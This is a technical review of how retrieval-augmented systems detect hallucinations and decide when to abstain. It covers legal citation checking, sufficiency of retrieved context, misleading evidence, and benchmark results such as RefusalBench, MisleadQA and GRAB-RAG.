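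A second search in the same system shows how much an empty result can depend on which documents are searched. If a claim cites a document that does not support it, the system searches everything else the agent retrieved. If it finds support there, it labels the error a wrong citation; otherwise, it labels the claim fabricated. Across six agents, wrong citations made up 34% to 67% of these two types of error. A claim labeled fabricated may still be true, because the agent could have remembered a fact that none of its retrieved documents contains.

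### Adding an instruction to abstain

A system can also tell the answering model to abstain when it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined such an instruction with a gate that does not rely on the model's own judgment. The gate blocks an answer if its support deficit S is above 0.55:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. P is the word overlap between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased version. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text, or zero if there is no text. This gate applies to the answer as a whole, unlike a relevance gate, which applies to each passage.

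The main test had 50 questions in five groups of ten. The supplied text contained the answer in one group, lacked it in another, gave two conflicting answers in a third, and was on the right topic but without the answer in a fourth. The fifth group had unanswerable questions with instructions to answer confidently. Three OpenAI models, all more than two years old, answered under four conditions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model hallucinated:

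| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. The table does not support this for the two stronger models, which reached zero with the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gate removed one hallucination in 50 questions. The instruction also made the two stronger models each abstain unnecessarily on one of the ten answerable questions. The gate alone never did this, but combining the two kept these abstentions because either mechanism can block an answer.

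The gate failed mainly on conflicting texts, where it let through seven of ten hallucinations from each of the two stronger models. Each model repeated one side consistently, in words that appeared in the text. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases are 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C. Together they give S = 0.54, just under the threshold.

A second test isolated the effect of missing evidence by using 100 questions with no supplied text. Any answer, even a correct one, counted as a hallucination. Without a safeguard, no model abstained. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions. The gate raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's total to 100 and blocked 98 or 99 answers from each of the other two models.

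The gate therefore helps when a model follows instructions poorly. But a program can check whether the search returned any text without using three samples and a rephrased question. A rule that abstains whenever the search returns nothing would have scored 100 with every model. Hintsanen's combination needs about 22 model calls per question, which would be justified only if they improve results when the search does return text.

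### When absence is evidence

A failed search is evidence that something does not exist only if searches fail more often when it does not exist than when it does. Zhan and colleagues gave agents 25 questions with an answer and 25 altered to have none. Salesforce's agent correctly reported no answer for 80% of the altered questions. But it also reported no answer for 80% of the whole set, so it must have done so about as often for questions that had one.

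Databases of named items, such as court decisions, allow an exact calculation. Let q be the share of citations that are invented, and h the share of real citations that a lookup finds. If no invented citation matches a record, Bayes' rule gives

P(invented | not found) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − h))

Take 10,000 citations of which 2%, or 200, are invented. The lookup finds none of those 200. The result then depends on how many of the 9,800 real citations are missing too:

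| Real citations in the database | Real citations not found | Invented citations not found | Probability that a missing citation is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,960 | 200 | 0.09 |
| 98% | 196 | 200 | 0.51 |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 200 | 0.95 |

Even if a database contains 98% of all real citations, a citation missing from it is about as likely to be real as invented. With the penalties used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, a detector would flag missing citations in the last two rows and narrowly pass them in the first.

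The table assumes that the lookup finds every record the database holds, but a poor search can cancel the benefit of an almost complete database. If the lookup misses 5% of the records, a search of the 99.9% database finds only 94.9% of real citations. It misses about 500 of them, and the probability in the last row falls from 0.95 to 0.29.

A developer can measure h by searching for items known to be real. For the staff handbook, the personnel department might list 50 rules that are in force, and the developer would count how many the search finds. For each miss, the developer can then read the corpus to see whether the document was absent or the search overlooked it, which separates two of the three causes. Estimating q requires a different source, such as a sample of answers that a person has checked. Both numbers can differ by topic, so an average for the whole corpus may be badly wrong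 for any one claim.

### Checking legal citations

Invented court cases have become a common problem. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions that involve material fabricated by AI. Hicks writes for Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. CourtListener's lookup tool compares citations with more than 18 million in that collection.

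A typical citation gives a volume, a reporter (a series of published decisions) and a page, so 576 U.S. 644 leads to *Obergefell v. Hodges*. The documentation, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, lists five results:

| Code | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One match | A case with this citation exists |
| 300 | Several matches | The citation is ambiguous |
| 400 | Unknown reporter, as in "33 Umbrella 422" | The citation is malformed or invented |
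| 404 | Valid form, but no match in CourtListener | The case may be invented, absent from the database or missed |
| 429 | Past the limit of 250 citations per request | Nothing, because no lookup took place |

The tool therefore labels a citation "Not Found" when it can't locate it. This means only that the search failed, and the case may still exist. The tool does not look up statutes or law journals.

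Software built on such a lookup can lose this distinction. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a test of a commercial checker that uses CourtListener. The checker marked the reviewer's made-up cases in red as invalid, with a message that the database did not contain them. It gave the same message for real cases that had only a citation from Westlaw, a subscription database with its own numbering (e.g. "2004 WL 123456"). It also marked some real cases invalid because the brief had abbreviated their names.

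Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, extracted 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. The briefs predate ChatGPT, so nearly all of the citations should be real. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or 10%. If 2% of citations in new filings were invented and CourtListener had no match for 10% of the real ones, the probability that an unmatched citation was invented would be only 0.17.

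The 2% is a guess, and the true share depends on who or what wrote the document. Liu and colleagues also had eight ChatGPT models draft legal documents from 92 prompts. The share of hallucinated citations was lowest, at 1.23%, for a GPT-4o model from 2024. It was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, and about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models. With these shares, the formula gives 0.11, 0.41 and 0.77. The true values should be somewhat lower, because some of the counted hallucinations are real citation numbers attached to the wrong case, and a lookup by number would find a match for those. For example, one document cited 995 F.2d 348 as "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", but that number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

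The missing 10% seems to conflict with Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources*, which puts the collection at more than 99% of published precedential case law in the United States. But most of the missing citations had Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which lawyers use for many decisions that never appear in a printed reporter. The calculation should therefore treat the two kinds of citation separately. If the lookup finds 99% of real reporter citations and 2% of citations are invented, a missing one has a 67% chance of being invented. If it finds almost no Westlaw numbers, real or invented, that chance stays at about 2%.

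AI models differ in how they treat a failed lookup. Liu and colleagues tested five as agents that could search CourtListener and the web. The test set contained 129 correct citations that the lookup tool could not find. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 24%. Although Qwen3.5 flagged more of the correct citations, it detected 97% of the non-existent ones, while GPT-5 detected all of them. Many of the non-existent citations had implausible numbers, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", so citations that models invent in real use may be harder to recognise.

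GPT-5 did better because it tried other sources and could leave a citation "pending". For example, when the lookup returned no match for 1996 WL 451054, it searched the web and found a court document with the same number and case name in a law school's archive. It treated the case as real but left its content unverified. For other citations, the number lookup failed even though the case was in CourtListener, and an open search found it. The count of citations verified in such ways is 24 of the 129 in the paper's main text but 41 in its appendix.

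Searching a second source can greatly change the probability that a citation was invented. Suppose that probability is 0.17 after the first failed lookup, and the second source would find 90% of the real cases that the first one missed. If the second search also fails, the odds of invention rise tenfold, from about 1:5 to about 2:1, and the probability rises to 0.67. Repeating the same query adds no information, yet GPT-5 looked up the same citation more than once in 32% of its runs. A second source also adds little if it has the same gaps as the first, which is likely for decisions that only paid databases hold.

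Some citations can't be found because they contain typing errors. The agent's checks led to the correction of more than ten mistakes in the original briefs, including a reference to 216 F.3d 659 that should have been 276 F.3d 659. A checker should flag such a citation without accusing the lawyer of inventing a case.

Finding a case shows that it exists, but Hicks warns that the lookup does not check whether the case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, and recommends reading it. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a tool that extracts the case citations from a filing and tries to check that each is authentic and supports the document's content. It uses language models inside an IBM framework that repeats a request until the output meets rules written as ordinary code. The team tested it on 26 court filings with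 falsified citations, and it took about eight minutes per document.

The announcement gives no error rates and does not specify how Mellea-LRC labels a citation it can't locate. A lawyer would need that label to interpret the result, especially for a Westlaw number, where a failed search of a free database is almost no evidence that the citation is fabricated.

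## When related passages do not settle the question

Suppose the search for the leave claim returns only the rule that requests must be in writing. The passage would pass any sensible relevance gate, but it doesn't state the limit on leave. Language models often answer anyway when given such a passage, so researchers need a test for whether a text settles a question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient context for a question if and only if some plausible answer exists given the information in the text. A plausible answer is one that could be an answer to that question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it while running.

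Sufficiency differs from both relevance and support. Take the question of how many days of leave staff may carry over, and the claim that the answer is ten:

| Passage | Relevant | Sufficient | Supports ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice about the canteen | No | No | No |
| Leave requests must be in writing | Yes | No | No |
| Staff may carry over five days | Yes | Yes | No, contradicts it |
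| Staff may carry over ten days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Retrieved text is sufficient if it entails some answer to the question, and it supports the model's answer if it entails that particular answer. Text that supports the model's answer is therefore always sufficient, but sufficient text may entail a different answer, so a detector can't pass a claim merely because the text is sufficient.

It is much easier to recognise that a passage is related to a question than that it contains enough evidence to answer it. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, counted how many of a question's words appear in a passage. This count ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones 99% of the time, but above unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage only 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

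The definition doesn't require the text to be true. The ten-day passage in the table is sufficient even if it comes from a superseded handbook. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a running system has no correct answer to compare with. Setiawan (2026) notes in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* that instructions to abstain likewise test whether the text is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

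### Multi-hop and ambiguous text

Some questions can be answered only by combining several facts. A text stating only that Bob's mother was born in New York does not settle where Bob was born. If the text also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, a reader can conclude that Bob was born there. Joren and colleagues let a reader combine facts in this way, but not infer connections that the text leaves out.

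Their treatment of ambiguity is looser. They consider "Ali lives in Paris" insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. They count the text as sufficient once it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend. But Ali could live in Texas and be on holiday in France. A careful reader would think France very likely but would not have to accept it, so this standard is weaker than support.

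In another example, the question is what sport Mia plays. The text describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this text sufficient because it gives an answer for either Mia. But their rule also requires the text to resolve the ambiguity, and this text doesn't show which Mia the question is about. A handbook that lets full-time staff carry over ten days and part-time staff five is similar. It answers the question for every employee, but it doesn't support the unqualified claim that staff may carry over ten days.

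### Rating sufficiency automatically

Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the criterion and one worked example. The model lists the smaller questions it would have to answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, then answers them and outputs a label. On 115 cases that people had labelled, the rater was right 93% of the time, and its precision and recall imply four false positives and four false negatives. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 96%.

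For comparison, they gave an NLI model the correct answer and asked whether the text entailed it. The model rarely classified insufficient text as sufficient, but it missed 27% of the sufficient cases. This pattern is to be expected when a model tests for one particular answer, because the text may support a different one.

Chen and colleagues ran the same rater prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model. Their test pairs a sufficient case with a similar insufficient one and measures how often the sufficient case gets the higher rating, with ties counting half. The rater scored 0.784, where chance is 0.5. This score isn't comparable with the 93% because the rater gives yes-or-no labels, which tied on 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. If 40% of all pairs were tied, the rater would have ordered 97% of the others correctly, and its usual mistake would be to give both cases the same label.

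Their own scorer, RINSE, reached 0.837 with three small models. One checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, another checks whether any passage offers an answer, and the third reads the passages together.

Raters can also be too strict. *S2G-RAG* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether a system should keep searching. The judge had a false-positive rate of 6.4%, but it called 31.6% of sufficient cases insufficient. In a search loop, that error usually causes an unnecessary search. A detector that abstained in every such case would withhold nearly a third of the verdicts it could have given.

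### Whether added text makes models abstain less

Joren and colleagues report that models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that any added text makes a model more confident.

These totals include questions that the text did answer, where abstaining less is an improvement. The paper's appendix links Gemini's 100% to FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, in which 77.4% of the texts were sufficient. An ideal system that relied only on the text would abstain on the other 22.6%. Gemini's 18.6% is close to that, though the model may have abstained on the wrong questions.

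The hand-labelled cases are more informative because they separate sufficient text from insufficient text. When the text was insufficient, Gemini abstained on 50% of questions and answered 40% wrongly. Claude abstained on 54% and answered 37% wrongly, and GPT-4o abstained on 62% and answered 15% wrongly. When the text was sufficient, Gemini still answered 14% of questions wrongly and GPT-4o 13%. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) finds accuracy near the maximum when the text is sufficient, but limits that result to its own questions on Mexican financial regulation and the models it tested.

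All the models Joren and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the Qwen3.5 family. They wrote 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after the search corpus's cut-off date. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

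Here, retrieved text made models abstain more. Providing five passages raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 3.7% to 71.3%. Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model abstained correctly.

The difference from the 2024 result probably comes mostly from the questions. Thakur and colleagues measured abstention only where neither the passages nor the model's memory should hold the answer. Without passages, models often invented a number or denied that the item existed. A list of four other materials can make it clear that the one in question is missing. Denials still made up 13.8% of responses with retrieval. They do not count as correct abstentions, because an old corpus cannot show that an item does not exist now.

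More searching undid part of the gain. When the models could request up to two further rounds of passages, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search on a question about an unfamiliar creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

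Related text can also make a model abstain too much. *MuninAI* used 199 questions about scientific papers in its corpus. Giving the models the five most similar documents raised abstention from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. Accuracy fell from 34% to 13% for Qwen3.6 and from 39% to 21% for Qwen3.8. The retrieved abstracts often lacked the requested value, and the models declined questions they could sometimes have answered from memory.

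*MuninAI*'s full system, which reads whole papers and requires a supporting sentence before it answers, handles the gap better. When the developers removed the source papers, the system abstained with each Qwen model on nearly nine in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly, though these subsets had only 32 and 27 questions. The contrast with *DeclineCraft* still suggests that further searching is safer when the system must quote its support than when the model only judges whether it has read enough.

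An instruction to abstain is not enough for many smaller models. Chen and colleagues told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the time when the answer was missing, and they refused up to 30% of the time when it was present.

### Refusing for the right reason

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, also test whether a model can identify what is wrong. They start with questions that strong models answer correctly, then have language models introduce one of six defects into the question or the text:

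| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" may mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The text omits the chief executive's name |
| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that does not exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two salaries |
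| No factual answer | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their dimensions |

Each defect comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a competent model should still answer. At the other two, it should refuse and give the code for the matching reason. The benchmark uses 176 ways to introduce these defects and keeps a case only if every checker model approves it. It has 1,600 single-document cases and 1,506 multi-document cases. An expert accepted 93% of the single-document cases sampled and 88% of the multi-document ones.

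DeepSeek-R1 had the highest refusal accuracy of more than 30 models on questions with several documents, at 47.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet led on single documents with 73.0% but dropped to 36.1% on several. A refusal with the wrong reason also counts as a failure, so a score below 50% does not mean that a model answered more than half of the defective questions. On single documents, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but its accuracy at naming the reason was 54.1%. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

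Models tended to choose "missing information" whatever the defect was. A detector might search again when information is missing, but show the user both sides of a contradiction. If it relied on the model's stated reason, it would often take the wrong action. In fact-checking, too, Pavlíček and colleagues point out that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

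*RefusalBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not hold for current models. At the time, extra reasoning raised Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Models also differ in how readily they refuse. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained unnecessarily on 25.9% of questions and GPT-5 on 6.5%.

### Right answers from insufficient text

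Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would also discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right on 35% to 62% of such cases in their benchmarks. They attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from training. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members, so a model can guess correctly. In other cases, the text supplies one fact and the model learned the rest in training. The rater's errors account for some cases too.

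The proportion depends heavily on the questions. On the hand-labelled set, which Joren and colleagues designed to be difficult, the models were right on only 8% to 23% of the insufficient cases. Accuracy on questions about a private staff handbook should be nearer the lower figures, since a model is unlikely to have learned the company's rules in training.

A strict rule of abstaining whenever the text is insufficient can lose many correct answers. In Musique, a set of questions that each combine two to four facts, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly, compared with 83.4% of the others. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer about 372 correctly from sufficient text and 340 from insufficient text. The strict rule would raise the share of correct responses from 71% to 83%, but it would lose nearly half of the correct answers.

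Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. Their method works as follows:

1. The system obtains an answer and a confidence. For open models, it samples 20 answers and asks the model five times whether the answer is correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, it asks for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and keeps the likelier one.
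2. A rater called FLAMe, with 24 billion parameters, labels the text sufficient (1) or insufficient (0).
3. A logistic regression, trained on examples with known outcomes, combines the two numbers into a predicted chance of hallucination.
4. The system abstains if that chance is above a threshold, which the developer sets according to how many questions the system should answer.

The regression has the form

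P(hallucination) = σ(w₀ + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency)

where σ is the function that Platt scaling uses to turn any number into a probability. With invented weights of 2, −4 and −1, an answer with a confidence of 0.6 has a 40% chance of being a hallucination if the text is insufficient and 20% if it is sufficient. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 has a 17% chance even with insufficient text. At a threshold of 30%, the system abstains only in the first case. The label shifts the decision without settling it.

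Compared with using confidence alone, the method produced a 2% to 10% higher share of correct answers among the questions the system answered. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, at the settings where the system answered the fewest questions. On Musique, the regression gave Gemma's sufficiency label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 23% of those questions correctly even with sufficient text, so sufficiency gave little reason to trust its answer.

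FLAMe is also a weaker rater than Gemini, with 88% accuracy on the hand-labelled cases. It rates the text in 1,600-token pieces, and the whole text counts as sufficient if any one piece does. It can therefore miss an answer that depends on facts in two pieces. The prompt printed in the paper swaps the definitions of FLAMe's two labels, which is probably a misprint given FLAMe's accuracy.

Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases with insufficient text. The trained model abstained on 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and hallucinated on 74.8%, up from 59.4%. Other training methods increase abstention, but they can also make a model decline answerable questions. In *DeclineCraft*, a three-billion-parameter model trained to abstain did so on 89.3% of unanswerable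 questions, compared with 35.7% for a comparison model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

### What a verifier has to certify

Whether to accept an answer based on insufficient text depends on what the system is meant to guarantee. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) defines a text's sufficiency as a given model's chance of answering correctly with it. Under this definition, the same passage can be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another, depending on each model's prior knowledge. The definition suits a system meant to give correct answers.

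A verdict of "supported" means that the evidence backs the claim. If the only passage is the rule about written requests, that verdict is wrong even if the model's ten-day limit is correct. An employee who follows the citation will not find the limit there. A verifier that certifies support must therefore abstain when the text is insufficient, however confident the model is.

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) applies this stricter rule. Its verifier takes a question, an answer and the retrieved passages, and labels the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. It scores each passage separately, then checks how well the whole set covers the claim and whether the passages conflict. The system gives the answer only if the label is "supported" and a score that penalises uncertainty is high enough.

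On a benchmark that removes or replaces necessary facts, *SURE-RAG* reached an average F1 of 0.91 across the three labels, compared with 0.73 for a GPT-4o judge and 0.65 for averaging the passage scores. But on HaluBench, a test of hallucination detection, its F1 for unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. The ability to detect a deliberately removed fact evidently does not carry over to other errors.

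Strictness is less of a drawback in a detector than in an answering system, because the detector can keep a claim it abstains on, mark it as unverified, and let the employee look up the rule. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* notes that Joren and colleagues' labels are binary, although a text may cover only part of a question. A verifier that checks each claim separately can pass the sentence about written requests and abstain on the one about ten days.

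An abstention is more useful if it identifies the missing fact. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) treats text as sufficient only if the answer follows by explicit rules from the facts in the text. Otherwise, the system reports which requirements remain open and searches for one of them next. For the leave question, the open requirement would be the number of days.

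## When the retrieved evidence is misleading

In the leave example, the superseded handbook is misleading because it still allows ten days, although the limit is now five. Misleading evidence also includes any other evidence that supports a false claim or leads a verifier to accept one.

### Five kinds of misleading support

In each row below, the claim is that staff may carry over ten days, and the true limit is five.

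| Kind | Passage | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A current guide that gives ten days because of a typing error | Yes |
| Outdated text | An undated old handbook with a limit of ten days | Yes |
| Different person or period | A ten-day limit for contractors, or for 2023 only | No |
| Opinion read as fact | A forum post arguing that ten days is the least staff deserve | No |
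| Selective framing | A newsletter reporting that the staff council voted for ten days, but not that the directors refused | No |

In the first two rows, the passage supports the claim, so "supported" is the right verdict even though the claim is false. In the other three, the verifier would accept the claim only if it misread the passage, so a better verifier could avoid the error. False documents planted in a corpus can have the same effect as honest mistakes or outdated pages.

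Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, give examples of such misreadings from Reddit posts about American politics. Models took a user's frustrated question, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as confirmation of a tax rise. They also took a post about an unrelated cost of $300 million as support for a figure of $300 billion. Misleading text can also make a verifier reject a true claim. Models rejected one about job growth in the 2000s because of a post with accurate but lower figures for 2024.

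*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares false passages with true ones about the wrong person, time or place. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions comes with one passage of each kind, and both point to the same wrong answer. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the true passage gives the 2016 figure, and the false one presents that figure as the 2015 wage. The models could also choose "insufficient information".

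The test included six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On questions they had answered correctly without any text, the true passage led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time and the false passage 75.4% of the time. The 29.3% figure is much higher because of OLMo 2 13B, which chose the wrong answer in 72.8% of cases, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. The rate also varied by type of mismatch. It was 7.6% on one set of questions about places and 73.6% on questions about people or things that share a name.

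When Wang and colleagues added a correct passage, the true but misplaced passage misled the models in only 0.9% of cases, but the false passage still misled them in 21.0%.

### Why the earlier checks let it through

Neither a relevance gate nor a sufficiency check tests whether a text is true. The old handbook is on the right topic and gives a number of days, so it passes both.

Checking whether a passage applies to the question could catch the passages about the wrong year or person, but not the false ones. Wang and colleagues asked their models to make this check regardless of whether the passage was true. The models judged 96% of the false passages applicable, which was correct. They recognised only 62.4% of the misplaced passages as not applicable, although every passage stated its year, place or subject. On 20.3% of the questions where a model had recognised the mismatch, it still chose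 the wrong answer in a separate request.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to answer only from applicable text and to abstain if there was none or it conflicted. With a misplaced passage, abstention rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, and wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. With a false passage, wrong answers fell only from 75.4% to 69.4%. Following the instruction in that case means giving the wrong answer, because the false passage is the only applicable text. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models had only a correct passage.

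### Calibrated for support but not for truth

Developers usually calibrate a verifier with labels that record whether a passage supports a claim. If the calibration is perfect, the evidence supports 90% of the claims scored 0.9. About 90% of those claims are true when the evidence is sound, but at most 10% are true when it is misleading, because the claims it supports are then false.

Let λ be the share of claims with score s whose evidence is misleading. If all of that other 10% are true, then

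P(true) = (1 − λ) × s + λ × (1 − s)

With a score of 0.9 and misleading evidence for one claim in ten, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Other shares give:

| Share of claims with misleading evidence | True claims among those scored 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |

The verifier's calibration error for support is zero in every row, so a test against support labels would not reveal the problem.

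With the penalties from the earlier Chow's rule example (10 for passing a bad claim and 1 for abstaining), the detector should pass a claim only if its chance of being false is below 10%. Even a claim with a perfect score of 1 has a chance λ of being false, so if more than one high-scoring claim in ten rests on misleading evidence, no score justifies passing a claim.

A developer could calibrate with labels for truth instead. Platt scaling would then map 0.9 to about 0.82, which is right on average if misleading evidence is as common in use as it was in the calibration examples. But a claim from the old handbook would get the same 0.82 as a claim from the current one. The share of misleading evidence also changes as documents age. For the leave claim, it goes from zero to one on the day the rule changes and stays there until someone updates the corpus.

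Misleading evidence can be especially common among false claims when the detector checks an answer against the same passages the answering model used. If that model took the figure of ten days from the old handbook, the detector will check the figure against the same outdated text, which supports it.

An answering model's own confidence is no better a guide to whether its answer is correct. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with different proportions of misleading text. Accuracy fell steadily as that proportion grew, while the models expressed more confidence in their wrong answers.

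### The same questions with missing and misleading text

Setiawan's benchmark GRAB-RAG, from August 2026, tests whether models abstain for missing evidence and misleading evidence alike. It takes 500 questions from Natural Questions, which mostly need one fact, and 500 from HotpotQA, which often need several. The model always gets five passages, in one of four conditions:

| Condition | Passages | Right response |
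|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five that contain the answer, with repeats if necessary | Answer |
| Degraded | Three that contain the answer and two related ones that do not | Answer |
| Missing | Five related passages without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One passage edited to give a wrong answer, and four related ones without any answer | Abstain |

For example, one passage names Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The misleading version names Anne Archer instead and still reads fluently. Such an edit was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions, and Setiawan compares missing and misleading text only on those.

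The three models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each ran under five policies. The first does not mention abstaining. The second adds an instruction to abstain if the text does not contain enough information, and the third has the model reason about whether the information is sufficient before deciding. The last two compare the passages with what the model learned in training.

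With the instruction to abstain, no model answered more than 1% of the questions on either dataset when the evidence was missing, but the models answered 41.6% on average when it was misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. The benchmark counts even the correct answers as failures because it tests whether the model detects unreliable text.

| Policy | Answered with misleading text | Answered with supportive text | Correct answers lost with supportive text |
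|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparing two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| NLI comparison | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly with supportive text under the plain instruction, so the plain instruction's rate there is 0% by definition. But on supportive text, the added instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct.

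Asking the model to reason first helped little, since more careful reasoning about whether the text contains an answer still finds one.

The share of misleading cases that the models answered averaged 41.6% but varied widely by dataset and model. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 74.3%, Qwen 71.3% and Phi 43.1%. On HotpotQA, they answered 27.9%, 19.4% and 13.6%. Setiawan suggests that a changed name in a HotpotQA passage often conflicts with the other facts the question depends on, which makes the change easier to detect. Phi also answered fewer questions when the text was supportive, so its lower figures partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

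Setiawan also writes that misleading text makes the models sure of their wrong answers, but the calibration results are weaker evidence for this than they look. The calibration error under the instruction to abstain was 0.42 with supportive text, 0.74 with misleading text, and 0.69 with missing text. When text was missing, the models abstained correctly and reported low confidence, which the measure also counts as an error.

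### Comparing the passages with the model's memory

In both comparison checks, the model first answers from the passages under the plain instruction. If the model abstains, the check abstains too. Otherwise, the model answers again without any passages. If it gives no answer from memory, or gives one with a confidence below 50 out of 100, the check keeps the answer from the passages.

If there is a confident answer from memory, the simpler check compares it with the answer from the passages. It accepts the answer from the passages if the two answers' word overlap, measured by F1, is at least 0.8, and abstains if not. In the other check, an NLI model takes each passage as a premise and the remembered answer as the hypothesis, and the system abstains if any passage contradicts that answer.

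These checks cut the answer rate on misleading text to 13.3% and 14.0%. But the simpler check discarded half of the correct answers the models had given with supportive text, and the NLI check discarded 31%. With degraded text, they discarded 55.7% and 51.4% of the correct answers.

Some of the apparent safety comes from answering less often in general. Dividing the answer rate on misleading text by the rate on supportive text gives 0.52 for the plain instruction, 0.40 for comparing two answers and 0.26 for the NLI check. These ratios are rough, because the supportive rate covers all 1,000 questions and the misleading rate only 532. Still, they suggest that the NLI check separates good text from bad considerably better than comparing two answers does, although the two methods' answer rates look equal on misleading text alone.

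The checks lose so many correct answers because they let the models' confident but wrong answers from memory override correct passages. Without passages, the models answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly, yet their average confidence when they did answer was 91.4 out of 100.

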